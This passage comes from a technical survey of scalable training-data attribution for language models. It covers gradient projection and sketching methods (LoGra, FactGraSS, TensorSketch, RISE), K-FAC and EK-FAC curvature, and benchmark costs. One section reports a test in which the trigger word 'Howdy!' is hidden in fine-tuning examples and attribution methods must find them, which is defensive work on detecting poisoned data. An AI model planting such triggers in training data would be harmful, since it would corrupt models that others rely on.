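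LogIX freezes all weights outside the layers it tracks, which saves work in a separate attribution pass. In a training run, however, the model then does less training than the baseline, so Nautiyal had to unfreeze the weights to compare timings fairly. Gradients recorded during training are also computed while the weights are still changing, so they can't replace gradients at the final checkpoint if the method needs those.

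*dattri-LLM* extends the approach to convolutional and embedding layers, whose gradients have a related structure. For layers without suitable factors, it projects the full gradient.

The factors are also not enough when a method rescales each entry of the gradient separately, as the Adam optimiser does. The rescaled matrix G is generally no longer a sum of one outer product per token, so the software has to form it in full. It can still project G with little computation, as P_out G P_inᵀ.

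### LoGra's add-on layer

LoGra can get the same numbers from automatic differentiation, the part of a deep-learning library that computes gradients. Choe and colleagues attach a small side branch to each linear layer. The branch consists of an encoder that multiplies by P_in, a bottleneck matrix A with k_out rows and k_in columns, and a decoder that multiplies by P_outᵀ. The layer then computes

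y = Wx + P_outᵀ A P_in x

and A starts at zero. The design resembles LoRA, but LoRA has no bottleneck and trains the encoder and decoder, whereas here they stay fixed and the only matrix of interest is A.

With A at zero, the branch adds nothing to y, so the model's outputs and loss stay the same. The gradient that the branch passes back to the layer's input, P_inᵀ Aᵀ P_out δ, is also zero, so earlier layers receive the same gradients as in the original model.

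A itself still has a gradient. Its input at token t is P_in x_t. The decoder multiplies by P_outᵀ on the way forward, so backpropagation multiplies by P_out on the way back, and the gradient at A's output is P_out δ_t. As in any linear layer, the gradient of the weights is the sum over tokens of output gradient times input:

∂L/∂A = Σ_t (P_out δ_t)(P_in x_t)ᵀ = P_out G P_inᵀ

This is the projected gradient. In the worked example, A would be a 1×2 matrix, and its gradient would be (10, 4). Raising A's first entry from 0 to 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.01, because that entry moves W in the direction whose slope is 10.

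The software reads this gradient but never uses it to update A. An update would make A nonzero, and later gradients would then come from a slightly different model.

The equivalence extends from a single gradient to the whole course of training. Torroba-Hennigen, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* that training only A, starting from zero, moves the model's weights along the same path as training W with gradients projected on both sides and each resulting update mapped back to the full weight matrix. The proof covers optimisers such as Adam, though AdamW needs an adjustment because of how it applies weight decay. Torroba-Hennigen and colleagues wanted to train large models with less memory, and they point out that several fine-tuning methods already train only a small matrix between two fixed ones.

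For attribution, this gives the projected score an exact interpretation. If A takes one gradient-descent step on a training example, the query's loss falls, to first order, by the learning rate times the dot product of the two projected gradients. The score is therefore exact to first order for a model that can learn only through A, and an estimate for the full model. How useful it is depends on how closely learning through A resembles learning with all the weights, and with random matrices there is no particular reason to expect a close match in any single layer. Choe and colleagues also tried choosing the matrices from the layer's own activations and output gradients.

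### Costs for one layer and for a whole model

For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer with 64 dimensions per side, k = 4,096. P_in and P_out have 64 × 4,096 entries each, or 524,288 in total, and together take up 2 MB in single precision. A dense matrix that reduces the same gradient to 4,096 numbers has one column for each of the layer's 16.8 million weights, so it has 69 billion entries and takes up 275 GB, more than the memory of any GPU in these experiments.

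The arithmetic falls as well. These are the multiplications for one example of 512 tokens:

| Step | Dense projection | Two-sided projection |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the full gradient | 8.6 billion | none |
| Projecting | 68.7 billion | 268 million |
| Multiplying the short vectors | none | 2 million |
| Total | 77.3 billion | 270 million |

The two-sided projection needs about 290 times fewer multiplications. It also adds less than 2% to the multiplications in the pass that produces its inputs. In this layer, the forward pass uses 16.8 million multiplications per token, and passing the gradient back to the previous layer uses as many again. Projecting and multiplying the two sides takes about half a million.

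The pass also uses less memory. A batch of 16 full gradients for this one layer takes up about 1.1 GB, while 16 projected gradients take up 262 kB.

If the software has already formed the full gradient, multiplying it by P_out and P_inᵀ takes about 1.1 billion multiplications, whatever the sequence length. Projecting the factors separately takes fewer multiplications up to about 2,060 tokens and more beyond that. Both methods take far fewer than a dense projection.

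Choe and colleagues estimate that the projection matrices for a whole 8-billion-parameter model take about 1 GB with LoGra and 128 TB with a dense projection. The LoGra figure is roughly consistent with the size of Llama3-8B, where projecting each side to 64 dimensions takes about 168 million entries for the linear layers in the 32 blocks, or 0.67 GB in single precision. The dense figure is 4,096 times the 32 GB that the weights occupy. It is the same whether one projection reduces the whole gradient to 4,096 numbers or separate projections reduce each layer's gradient to 4,096 numbers, so the comparison is fair for methods that work layer by layer.

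Projecting this way takes little computation, which allows a larger k, and disk space then becomes the limit. Doubling the dimensions on both sides doubles the computation for projecting but quadruples the size of the gradient store. Choe and colleagues used 128 dimensions per side in small experiments and 64 with Llama3-8B-Instruct to save disk space.

### LoGra on a billion tokens

Choe and colleagues measured the speed of the full system with Llama3-8B-Instruct and a random sample of a billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Their example code tracks only the linear layers in the feed-forward parts of the model. Llama3-8B has 96 of these layers, and the projection reduces their combined gradient from 5.6 billion numbers, one per weight, to about 393,000.

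The work has two phases. In the logging phase, the software computes and saves the projected gradients of all the training text, along with the curvature statistics. On one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, LoGra processed 3,430 tokens per second one sequence at a time, using 23 GB. With batches of 16, it processed 4,696 tokens per second and used 79 GB. At the higher speed, a billion tokens take about 59 hours.

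EK-FAC also has to fit its curvature approximation before it can score anything. The two fitting steps ran at 1,740 and 419 tokens per second and almost filled the GPU's memory at one sequence per batch. EK-FAC doesn't save training gradients, so it needed 89 GB of disk space, compared with 3.5 TB for LoGra.

In the second phase, the software compares queries with training sequences. The unit of speed here is the number of pairs per second, each pair being one training sequence and one query:

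| Method | Training sequences per batch | Queries per batch | Pairs per second | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 4 | 4 | 12.2 | 75 GB |
| LoGra | 256 | 4 | 1,600 | 14 GB |
| LoGra | 256 | 256 | 79,004 | 15 GB |

The ratio between the last row and the first is about 6,500, which is the speedup Choe and colleagues report in their abstract. In this phase, LoGra reads the training gradients from disk, while EK-FAC recomputes them for every batch of queries. Neither method projects any training gradients here, so very little of the speedup comes from faster projection.

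Dividing the speeds by the number of queries shows that EK-FAC processes about three training sequences per second. The estimate of 11,300 hours for 256 queries implies sequences of roughly 500 tokens, so EK-FAC processes about 1,600 tokens per second. This is close to the speed of its first fitting step, so recomputing the gradients evidently takes up most of its time. LoGra processes 400 sequences per second with four queries, which makes it 131 times as fast as EK-FAC at an equal number of queries.

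The remaining factor of 49 comes from handling 256 queries at once. LoGra still processes about 310 training sequences per second with that many queries, so a 64-fold increase in queries slows it by less than a quarter. Loading gradients from disk limits the speed, and comparing them with more queries takes little extra time. To reduce the wait for data, Choe and colleagues read the store in order through memory-mapped files, which the operating system treats as if they were in memory, and load the next batch while the GPU works on the current one.

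Recomputing gradients doesn't inherently limit EK-FAC to four queries per batch. If the query compression of Grosse and colleagues let 256 queries share each pass without slowing it down, EK-FAC would reach about 780 pairs per second. LoGra would then be about 100 times as fast, which is a better estimate of the speedup from storing the training gradients.

The comparison of speeds also leaves out the logging phase. At 79,004 pairs per second, scoring 256 queries against the whole sample takes about an hour and three quarters. Including logging, the first batch of queries takes about 61 hours, compared with 11,300 for EK-FAC without its own preparation, so it is about 185 times faster. Later batches don't repeat the logging and get the full speedup, so a gradient store helps much more with a steady stream of queries than with a single batch. EK-FAC's scores were slightly more accurate in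 retraining tests on smaller models.

In exchange for the speedup, the store takes up about 3.5 kB of disk space per token, several hundred times as much as the text itself. At the price Choe and colleagues quote, about $0.03 per terabyte per hour, storage costs about $77 a month. This is small compared with the roughly $240 of GPU time for logging and the $45,000 that one batch of queries would cost with EK-FAC.

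Even so, disk space limited the experiment to a billion tokens. Choe and colleagues write that with a petabyte of storage they could have handled more than 100 billion tokens using the same computing resources. At the same storage per token, the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3's full pretraining data would need about 52 petabytes. Logging the gradients would cost around $3.5 million in GPU time, and the disks almost $14 million a year. At this experiment's reading speed, one machine would need about three years to read the store for each batch of queries.

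## Masks and sparse sketches in place of dense projection matrices

LoGra's two projection matrices are small but dense, so the activations and output gradients of every token still go through a full matrix multiplication. Hu and colleagues replace it with a mask that drops most of the coordinates and a random matrix that consists almost entirely of zeros, both of which require less computation. They call the combination GraSS, and the version for linear layers FactGraSS.

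### The sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform

A dense projection adds every entry of the gradient, with a random weight, to every one of the k outputs. The sparse Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform adds each entry to only a few outputs, and Hu and colleagues use just one. For each entry, the software draws an output slot and a sign at random, then keeps these choices for all examples. Here is the flattened gradient from the earlier example going into three slots:

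```
entry     1   -1    6    3    4   -1
slot      1    3    2    1    3    2
sign      +    +    -    -    +    -

slot 1:   1 - 3 = -2
slot 2:  -6 + 1 = -5
slot 3:  -1 + 4 =  3
```

The query in that example had the flattened gradient (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which the same slots and signs turn into (1, −1, 0). The dot product of the two short vectors is 3 instead of the true 7 because of collisions. The query's first entry shares slot 1 with the training gradient's 3, contributing −3, and its third entry shares slot 2 with the training gradient's last −1, contributing −1. With other signs these errors would have been positive, so they cancel on average.

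For any one pair of gradients, the variance of the error is the same as with a dense matrix of random signs, but the errors are distributed differently. For example, suppose two gradients of length one each have a single nonzero entry, in different places. The sparse transform gives exactly the right answer, zero, unless the two entries land in the same slot, which happens with probability 1/k and produces an error of 1. A dense matrix almost always gives a small error, typically around 1/√k. When gradients spread over many entries, any single collision has little effect on the error.

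The transform needs one addition per entry, whatever k is. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, that means 16.8 million additions, while a dense projection to 4,096 numbers needs 68.7 billion multiplications. The software can also skip zero entries. Hu and colleagues note that ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, produces many zeros in the gradient of a single example. Averaging over a batch loses this sparsity, because different examples have their zeros in different places. Language models such as GPT-2 and Llama benefit less, because their smoother activation functions rarely give exact zeros.

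### Small outputs make it slow

The sparse transform alone requires the full gradient as input, and for a linear layer, forming that gradient takes most of the computation. One remedy is to keep LoGra's two-sided structure and replace P_in and P_out with sparse matrices. Reducing 4,096 activations to 64 numbers would then take 4,096 additions instead of 262,144 multiplications.

In practice, compressing the gradients with sparse matrices on both sides was about six times slower than with LoGra on GPT2-small with 64 dimensions per side, taking 136.5 seconds instead of 22.2. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, but threads that write to the same slot must wait for each other, and with 4,096 inputs and 64 slots, each slot receives an average of 64 inputs. The writes are also scattered across memory, whereas the standard routines for dense matrix multiplication use the hardware very efficiently.

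Hu and colleagues wrote custom GPU code to reduce the waiting, which makes the transform competitive on long vectors. For the step from 4,096 to 64, their slides list two remaining problems, the fixed overhead of many small jobs and the collisions. The overhead seems to be the larger problem, because the same run took slightly less time with 16 dimensions per side (132.5 seconds) than with 64, even though four times as many inputs map to each slot.

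### Random and learned masks

A random mask, chosen once, keeps k of the gradient's p coordinates and drops the rest. Applying it takes only k steps, since the software doesn't need to read the other coordinates.

Hu and colleagues also fit masks to data. They give each coordinate j an adjustable number S_j, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a weight between 0 and 1. Multiplying each entry of a gradient g by its weight gives a softly masked gradient ĝ. Gradient-based optimisation then looks for the S that maximises

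average over queries of corr(g_i·g_query, ĝ_i·ĝ_query) − λ Σ_j σ(S_j)

The correlation is computed over the training examples i, so it is high when the masked gradients give nearly the same scores as the full ones. The penalty pushes the weights towards zero. This λ is unrelated to damping. The mask keeps the coordinates whose final weights are at least 0.5, so λ only indirectly controls how many are kept. The mask is fitted once, before the main pass over the data, and it is fitted to the plain gradient dot product even if it is later used for an influence function.

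GraSS applies a mask first and the sparse transform second. The mask shortens the gradient to an intermediate length k′, and the transform mixes those k′ entries into k slots. Both steps take time proportional to k′, which can be a tiny fraction of p. Hu and colleagues tested this with TRAK on an image classifier, ResNet9, with 4.8 million weights and on a music model, Music Transformer, with 13.3 million. The baseline is the structured projection from TRAK's own code, the fast Johnson-Lindenstrauss transform. These are the LDS values and compression times at k = 8,192:

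| Compression | ResNet9 | Music Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Structured projection | 0.475 in 81.9 s | 0.401 in 269.9 s |
| Sparse transform | 0.475 in 17.5 s | 0.386 in 21.3 s |
| GraSS, random mask | 0.455 in 0.40 s | 0.376 in 0.74 s |
| Random mask alone | 0.424 in 0.13 s | 0.319 in 0.52 s |
| Learned mask alone | 0.429 in 0.11 s | 0.373 in 0.43 s |

GraSS kept 32,768 coordinates here, which is 0.7% of ResNet9's weights and 0.25% of Music Transformer's, and its LDS was 4% to 6% lower than the structured projection's. On Music Transformer, learning the mask helped a lot when the mask was used alone, but when the sparse transform followed it, the learned mask scored slightly lower than the random one (0.366 against 0.376).

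### FactGraSS in three steps

For linear layers, forming the full gradient would cancel these savings. FactGraSS therefore applies the masks to the activations and output gradients before multiplying them:

1. Keep a fixed subset of coordinates on each side, chosen at random or by a learned mask.
2. Multiply the two shortened vectors for each token and sum over tokens, which gives a small matrix.
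3. Flatten the matrix and apply the sparse transform to reduce it to k numbers.

In the two-token example, suppose the masks keep the first and third inputs and both outputs:

```
1. mask:      token 1:  x = (1, 2)   δ = (1, -1)
              token 2:  x = (0, 1)   δ = (2,  1)

2. multiply   [  1  2 ]     [ 0  2 ]     [  1  4 ]
   and sum:   [ -1 -2 ]  +  [ 0  1 ]  =  [ -1 -1 ]

3. sketch:    (1, -1, 4, -1) goes into two slots
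              slot 1:   1 + 1 =  2
              slot 2:  -1 - 4 = -5
```

The matrix after step 2 is the full gradient G without its second column, which happens to contain G's largest entry, 6. Masking both sides is a two-sided projection in which each row of P_in and P_out contains a single 1, so it returns some of G's entries unchanged.

Applying the sparse transform after the masks and the sum over tokens avoids both causes of the slowdown. For a final size of 4,096, or 64 × 64, the masks keep twice the final width on each side, which is 128 coordinates. The transform then reduces 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers to 4,096, so on average only four inputs share a slot. It runs once per sequence instead of twice per token because the sum over tokens comes first.

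### When FactGraSS needs less arithmetic

Take a square layer of width d with r dimensions per side after compression, so that p = d² and k = r². LoGra's projections take on the order of d·r = √(pk) multiplications per token. FactGraSS keeps c·r coordinates per side, and the outer product of the two shortened vectors takes (c·r)² = c²k multiplications. It therefore needs less arithmetic if c²k ≤ √(pk), or

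c ≤ (p/k)^(1/4)

For a width of 4,096 and k = 4,096, the ratio p/k is also 4,096, so the limit on c is its fourth root, 8. The usual choice of c = 2 is well within that limit. Hu and colleagues state the same condition for the whole matrix instead of each side, allowing an intermediate size of up to 64 times k. The limit on c is lower in narrower layers, at about 3.5 for the 768-by-768 layers of GPT2-small.

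The formula ignores constant factors, and an exact count is more favourable to FactGraSS. At c = 2, FactGraSS takes 16,384 multiplications per token, while LoGra takes about 528,000, or 32 times as many. The two counts are equal when c is about 11.

### Measured speed and accuracy

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy on GPT2-small, which they fine-tuned on 4,656 sequences of 512 tokens from WikiText. They scored the training sequences with an influence function that treats each layer separately, and computed the LDS from 50 random halves of the training set. Each cell gives the LDS and the compression time:

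| Compression | k = 256 | k = 1,024 | k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.119 in 20.5 s | 0.182 in 21.0 s | 0.234 in 22.2 s |
| Sparse transform on each side | 0.124 in 132.5 s | 0.190 in 133.4 s | 0.239 in 136.5 s |
| Random masks | 0.103 in 5.5 s | 0.148 in 5.4 s | 0.239 in 5.6 s |
| Learned masks | 0.100 in 5.9 s | 0.162 in 6.0 s | 0.227 in 5.8 s |
| FactGraSS, random masks | 0.113 in 6.6 s | 0.178 in 7.4 s | 0.236 in 6.3 s |
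| FactGraSS, learned masks | 0.110 in 7.3 s | 0.186 in 8.6 s | 0.238 in 6.3 s |

At k = 4,096, FactGraSS is 3.5 times as fast as LoGra and equally accurate. The scores have no error bars, so the small differences in that column don't establish a ranking. Raising k from 256 to 4,096 matters much more, roughly doubling the LDS for every method. The final sparse transform seems worthwhile at k = 1,024, where random masks alone score clearly lower than FactGraSS, but it has no visible benefit at k = 4,096.

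The researchers then ran the method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one H200 GPU, using a billion tokens of OpenWebText. With k at 4,096 per layer, LoGra compressed 26,863 tokens per second and FactGraSS compressed 73,811, about 2.7 times as many. The whole caching stage, which includes computing the gradients and saving them, sped up by only 18%, from 7,367 to 8,681 tokens per second.

Compression accounts for only 37 of the 136 seconds that LoGra's caching stage takes for a million tokens. FactGraSS cuts this to 14 seconds, but the other 100 or so seconds remain, mostly for the forward and backward passes and for writing to disk. Even if compression took no time, caching would be at most about 38% faster than with LoGra. Over the full billion tokens, FactGraSS saves a little under six hours out of 38.

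A 32-fold reduction in arithmetic gives only a 2.7-fold speedup because arithmetic isn't the bottleneck in the compression step either. LoGra needs about four times as many multiplications at k = 4,096 as at k = 256, but its compression speed falls by less than 2%. Moving data and launching many small operations probably take most of the time, so more efficient code for LoGra might close part of the gap.

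FactGraSS's accuracy on Llama is unknown. Hu and colleagues show examples in which the retrieved text fits the model's output, but they removed outliers such as error messages and then picked the most relevant of the top ten results. FactGraSS's gradient store is no smaller than LoGra's at the same k. The last step of FactGraSS mixes the rows and columns of the small matrix, so anyone who wants to compress the store further with low-rank factors would do better to stop after the masks.

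### Why dropping coordinates at random works

Random masks match LoGra at k = 4,096 although they discard more than 99% of each layer's gradient. Hu and colleagues motivate masking with evidence that neural networks contain many redundant weights and that distributed training still works when machines exchange only a small part of each gradient update. Methods that exploit this redundancy usually keep the largest weights or updates, but a random mask ignores their size. If only a few weights mattered, a random mask would miss most of them, so its success suggests that the useful information is spread across many weights.

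The statistics of sampling support this. Multiplied by p/k, the dot product of two randomly masked gradients equals the true dot product on average, and the constant factor doesn't affect the ranking. If the mask picks each coordinate independently with probability k/p, the variance of the error is about

(p/k) Σ_i g_i² g′_i²

For two unit-length gradients whose entries all have the same magnitude, the sum is 1/p and the variance is 1/k. A dense random projection has about the same variance when the gradients are nearly orthogonal. If all the energy of both gradients lies in the same 1% of entries, the variance rises to 100/k, and the typical error is ten times larger. Masks therefore match dense projections for evenly spread gradients but are much worse for concentrated ones. Masking each side separately adds some risk because it keeps or drops whole rows and columns.

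The influence function makes uneven gradients less of a problem because its curvature matrix is computed from the same masked gradients. Without damping, the inverse curvature would cancel the effect of doubling one coordinate in every gradient, leaving all the scores unchanged. A coordinate that is large for all examples then gets no extra weight. It still matters which directions in weight space survive the compression, but a random mask and a random dense projection both choose them without regard to the data.

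As with LoGra's add-on layer, the masked score can be interpreted, to first order, as describing a model that can train only certain weights, in this case the ones the masks keep. If the masks cover all 48 linear layers in GPT2-small's blocks, at k = 4,096 this model could train about 197,000 weights, or 42 per training sequence. That may well be enough for it to respond to the data much as the full model does. In the Music Transformer experiment, the mask kept at most 8,192 weights in the whole model, and the random mask performed much worse than the structured projection.

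None of these explanations has been tested directly. A simple test would be to measure how evenly the gradient entries are spread in each layer and check whether masks do worse in the layers where a few rows or columns dominate.

### TensorSketch

The sparse transform works poorly on each side because the sides are so short. If the result should have 4,096 numbers, each side can have only 64. With TensorSketch, each side can have as many slots as the final result. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues use it in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026), a paper on language models that pass their activations through the same block of layers several times before producing an output.

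The method starts with a sparse transform on each side, called CountSketch in the data-stream literature. Both sides use m slots, numbered from 0. If input j goes to slot a and output i goes to slot b, the product x_j·δ_i goes to slot a + b of the result, wrapping around to 0 after the last slot. Its sign is the product of the signs assigned to j and i. This defines a sparse transform of the whole outer product, but the software needs random numbers only for the two sides.

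The rule also gives a fast way to compute the result. Treat the two sketches as the coefficients of two polynomials. Multiplying polynomials adds up the products of coefficients according to the sum of their exponents, which is exactly what the slots require. The operation, with wrap-around, is a circular convolution. For the first token of the worked example, let m be 3, put each input in its own slot with a plus sign, and put the two outputs in slots 0 and 1 with signs plus and minus:

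```
x = (1, 0, 2)   sketch = (1, 0, 2)
δ = (1, -1)     sketch = (1, 1, 0)

slot 0:  1×1 + 2×1 = 3    (the 2×1 wraps around from slot 3)
slot 1:  1×1       = 1
slot 2:  2×1       = 2
```

The fast Fourier transform turns a convolution into an entry-by-entry product, so the work per token grows with d_in + d_out + m log m. For a layer with d_in = d_out = 4,096 and m = 4,096, that is about 57,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. The sketch is linear and G is a sum over tokens, so adding the tokens' sketches gives the sketch of G.

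Kaissis and colleagues prove that the dot product of two sketches equals, on average, the dot product of the two gradients, with a variance of at most (6/m + 4/m²) times the product of their squared lengths. The best earlier bound had 8/m in place of that factor. At m = 2,048, the standard deviation is at most about 5.4% of the product of the lengths. For some pairs of matrices, the variance comes arbitrarily close to the new bound, so no smaller bound holds in general.

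Looped transformers need strong compression because the gradient of a shared weight matrix is a sum over the passes through the block, and with 32 passes each example has 32 gradients. Kaissis and colleagues keep the passes separate for the query, which splits its TracIn score into one part per pass and indicates when during the computation a training example matters.

The sketches were tested on a looped model with 135 million parameters and 32 passes, using m = 2,048 for each of 48 weight tensors. This takes about 1,000 times less memory than storing the full gradients, so the batch size on a 48 GB GPU could rise from 4 to 40. The relative error was 2.2% for TracIn scores and 3.9% for the scores of individual passes. The error fell as m increased, almost exactly as the theory predicts. Computing the scores at a batch size of 40 added 2.55 seconds per checkpoint to the forward pass time.

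These figures show that the sketches reproduce gradient dot products accurately, but not how well those dot products, which have no curvature correction, predict retraining. The split of influence by pass is still informative. In a model trained on Sudoku, hard puzzles had their influence in later passes than easy ones, and they also gained more from extra passes. In a 328-million-parameter chat model, the last pass usually accounted for at least half of the influence on a set of maths problems.

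### Sketching the output layer

A language model's output layer has one output for every token in the vocabulary, so its output gradients have tens of thousands of entries. In a model with about 7 billion parameters, the gradient of this layer alone has around 130 million entries. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution and Valuation* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces RISE, a method that uses only this layer.

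The output gradient at each position is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3, its entry is −0.7. Both this vector and the layer's input, the final hidden state h, are available after the forward pass, so RISE needs no backward pass.

Most of the vector's entries are tiny, so they add little to its energy, the sum of its squared entries. Ran and colleagues found that the entries for the 128 most likely tokens and the correct one hold 99.6% of the energy while covering 0.24% of the vocabulary. RISE drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A sparse transform can skip the zeros, so it needs only about 129 additions, whereas a dense projection to 64 numbers would take millions of multiplications.

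RISE sketches the shortened output gradient, r, and h separately, multiplies the sketches and sums over tokens. It then does the same with g = Wᵀr in place of r, where W is the output layer's weight matrix. The vector g is the model's average predicted token embedding minus the embedding of the correct token, so two examples can match on g even if they use different words with similar meanings. The product of g and h is also the gradient that a linear layer with identity weights would have if inserted just before the output layer. The final score is a weighted sum of the two dot products.

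RISE scales every sketch to length one before multiplying, so a badly predicted token counts no more than a well-predicted one. A true gradient would give the badly predicted token more weight. The scores therefore measure gradient-based similarity and don't estimate the gradient dot product.

Ran and colleagues justify using only the output layer in RISE by the size of its gradient. In the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-32B, the output layer's gradient energy is 27.8 times that of the average transformer layer. But they estimate that this layer typically holds only about 30% of the total gradient energy in large models, so RISE leaves out most of it.

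Their main test hides a trigger word, "Howdy!", in some of 5,000 fine-tuning examples and asks each method to find them. The comparison includes TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, and RapidIn, which compresses the gradients of the whole model with random projections. The results for Pythia-1B are below. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve for the five highest- and five lowest-ranked examples, where 1 is perfect:

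| Method | Index size | Time to build | Time per query | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, larger sketches | 60.8 MB | 44 s | 17.6 ms | 0.996 |
| RISE, smaller sketches | 16.9 MB | 42 s | 17.4 ms | 0.965 |
| TrackStar | 163 MB | 116 s | 590 ms | 0.653 |
| RapidIn | 1.6 GB | 27 min | 8.0 s | 0.190 |

The smaller index is about 1/95 the size of RapidIn's, and Ran and colleagues report reductions of up to 112 times. On OLMo-3-32B, RISE needed 6.2 MB and scored 0.962, while RapidIn ran out of memory.

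The accuracy figures are less convincing than the savings. Finding a trigger word is an ideal task for a method that compares predictions token by token, and the test checks whether an example contains the word, not whether it changed the model. On Pythia-6.9B, RISE had the best average over three tasks, at 0.912 against 0.737 for RapidIn and 0.732 for TrackStar. TrackStar was slightly better at separating financial from medical text, and RapidIn at telling good text from junk. RISE's lead over RapidIn comes entirely from the trigger task. The averages also combine results from a model fine-tuned on the data and one that had never seen it. On the trigger task with Pythia-1B, RapidIn scored about 0.78 with one of these models and 0.13 with the other, and the table appears to show the lower score.

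In a test of data selection, OLMo-3-32B ranked 50,000 texts, of which a tenth were good and the rest junk. 87.6% of RISE's top 5,000 texts were good, compared with 65.1% for TrackStar and 63.8% for BM25, a standard keyword search. Pythia-1B then trained further on each selection. With RISE's selection, it reached a perplexity of 2.33 on good text (lower is better), compared with 6.63 with TrackStar's. Its accuracy on a set of science questions stayed at about 27%.

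## Using curvature to choose directions and to score queries

Random projections and random masks treat all directions in weight space alike, although gradients are much larger along some than others. The curvature of the loss can help choose which directions to keep and how to weight them when a query arrives. The obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix H. A 4,096-by-4,096 layer has 16.8 million weights, so its H has about 281 trillion entries and would take up more than a petabyte.

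### K-FAC

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces H with two matrices that fit easily in memory. Martens and Grosse introduced it in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) to speed up training.

Take a layer that receives one vector per example, so that its flattened gradient is x ⊗ δ. In a language model, the layer's Gauss-Newton curvature is the average of this vector times its own transpose, provided that the output gradients come from next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. (Real next tokens give a related matrix that many methods use as a substitute.) Written out, the curvature is

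H = average of (xxᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ)

K-FAC averages each side separately:

H ≈ C_in ⊗ C_out, where C_in = average of xxᵀ and C_out = average of δδᵀ

This approximation would be exact if the activations and output gradients were statistically independent. For the 4,096-wide layer, C_in and C_out together have 33.6 million entries and take up 134 MB.

Their eigenvectors give directions for the whole gradient. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. If a is an eigenvector of C_in with eigenvalue α, and b is an eigenvector of C_out with eigenvalue β, then

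(C_in ⊗ C_out)(a ⊗ b) = C_in a ⊗ C_out b = αβ (a ⊗ b)

Each pair of eigenvectors, a from the input side and b from the output side, gives an eigenvector of the approximate curvature with eigenvalue αβ, the product of their eigenvalues. With 4,096 eigenvectors on each side, there are 16.8 million pairs, as many as there are weights. The gradient's coordinate along a pair is bᵀGa, which for a single token equals (a·x)(b·δ).

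To apply the damped inverse to a query's gradient, the software multiplies G by the two eigenvector matrices, which gives all the coordinates at once. It then divides each coordinate by αβ + λ and reverses the multiplication to return to the original basis.

### EK-FAC

The independence assumption can fail badly. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs sees only two examples, equally often:

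```
example 1:   x = (2, 0)   δ = (1, 0)
example 2:   x = (0, 1)   δ = (0, 2)

C_in  has eigenvalues 2 and 0.5
C_out has eigenvalues 0.5 and 2
```

The eigenvectors here are simply the individual inputs and outputs. K-FAC's eigenvalues are very different from the average squared coordinates of the gradients:

| Direction | K-FAC | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, output 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 |
| Input 1, output 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0 |
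| Input 2, output 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0 |
| Input 2, output 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 2 |

K-FAC assigns the highest curvature to a direction in which neither example has any gradient. George, Laurent and colleagues introduced EK-FAC in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018). EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but uses the measured values as eigenvalues. They prove that no other choice of eigenvalues for these directions gives a smaller total squared error in the entries of H, so EK-FAC is never a worse approximation than K-FAC by this measure. They caution that a better approximation of H doesn't guarantee a better result after inversion.

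EK-FAC's correction to the eigenvalues seems to matter for attribution. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits and computed influence scores with a series of curvature approximations. Better approximations consistently gave better scores, and K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused most of the error. EK-FAC's directions may still not be the true eigenvectors of H, in which case it ignores correlations between the coordinates.

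In language models, each sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens. The curvature for T tokens is T times that of a single token if their contributions are independent, and T² times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues expect this factor to vary by direction, since a text's topic persists across tokens while grammatical roles change from one token to the next. They therefore fit C_in and C_out as if every token were a separate example, but measure the corrected eigenvalues on gradients summed over each sequence.

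EK-FAC has to store both eigenvector matrices and one eigenvalue per weight. For a square layer, that is three times as many numbers as there are weights, and for a 4,096-by-14,336 layer it is 4.8 times as many.

### LoGra's PCA initialisation

LoGra can use these eigenvectors in place of random matrices. The rows of P_in are then the k_in eigenvectors of C_in with the largest eigenvalues, and the rows of P_out are the top k_out eigenvectors of C_out. This amounts to principal component analysis (PCA) on each side separately, which finds the directions with the most energy.

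Choe and colleagues justify keeping the large components with their argument that damping already suppresses the small ones. Write each gradient as a sum of terms c_i√μ_i e_i, where e_i is an eigenvector of H and μ_i its eigenvalue. If H equals the average of the gradients times their own transposes, then the average of c_i² is 1 in every direction. They assume that query gradients follow the same distribution, because the queries are text that the model itself has produced. The influence score becomes

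Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + λ) · c_i c′_i

where c_i belongs to the training example and c′_i to the query. Without damping, every direction would contribute about equally and there would be no reason to prefer the large components.

In retraining tests, the PCA version was more accurate than the random one for a small network on FMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. It did relatively poorly for GPT2 on WikiText, so Choe and colleagues used random matrices for their large models. They attribute the GPT2 result to their use of the original form of K-FAC, which does not account for weights shared across tokens and whose top eigenvectors may have missed the large components of GPT2's curvature.

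Treating tokens as separate examples isn't obviously a mistake, though it may be one. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) calls this version K-FAC-expand and proves it exact for deep linear networks whose loss has a separate term for each token, as a language model's does. The proof doesn't cover real transformers, which aren't linear. However, EK-FAC gets its directions in the same way, and it was slightly more accurate than LoGra on the same GPT2 benchmark. Unlike LoGra's initialisation, it uses all the pairs and corrects their eigenvalues.

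### What a rectangular choice misses

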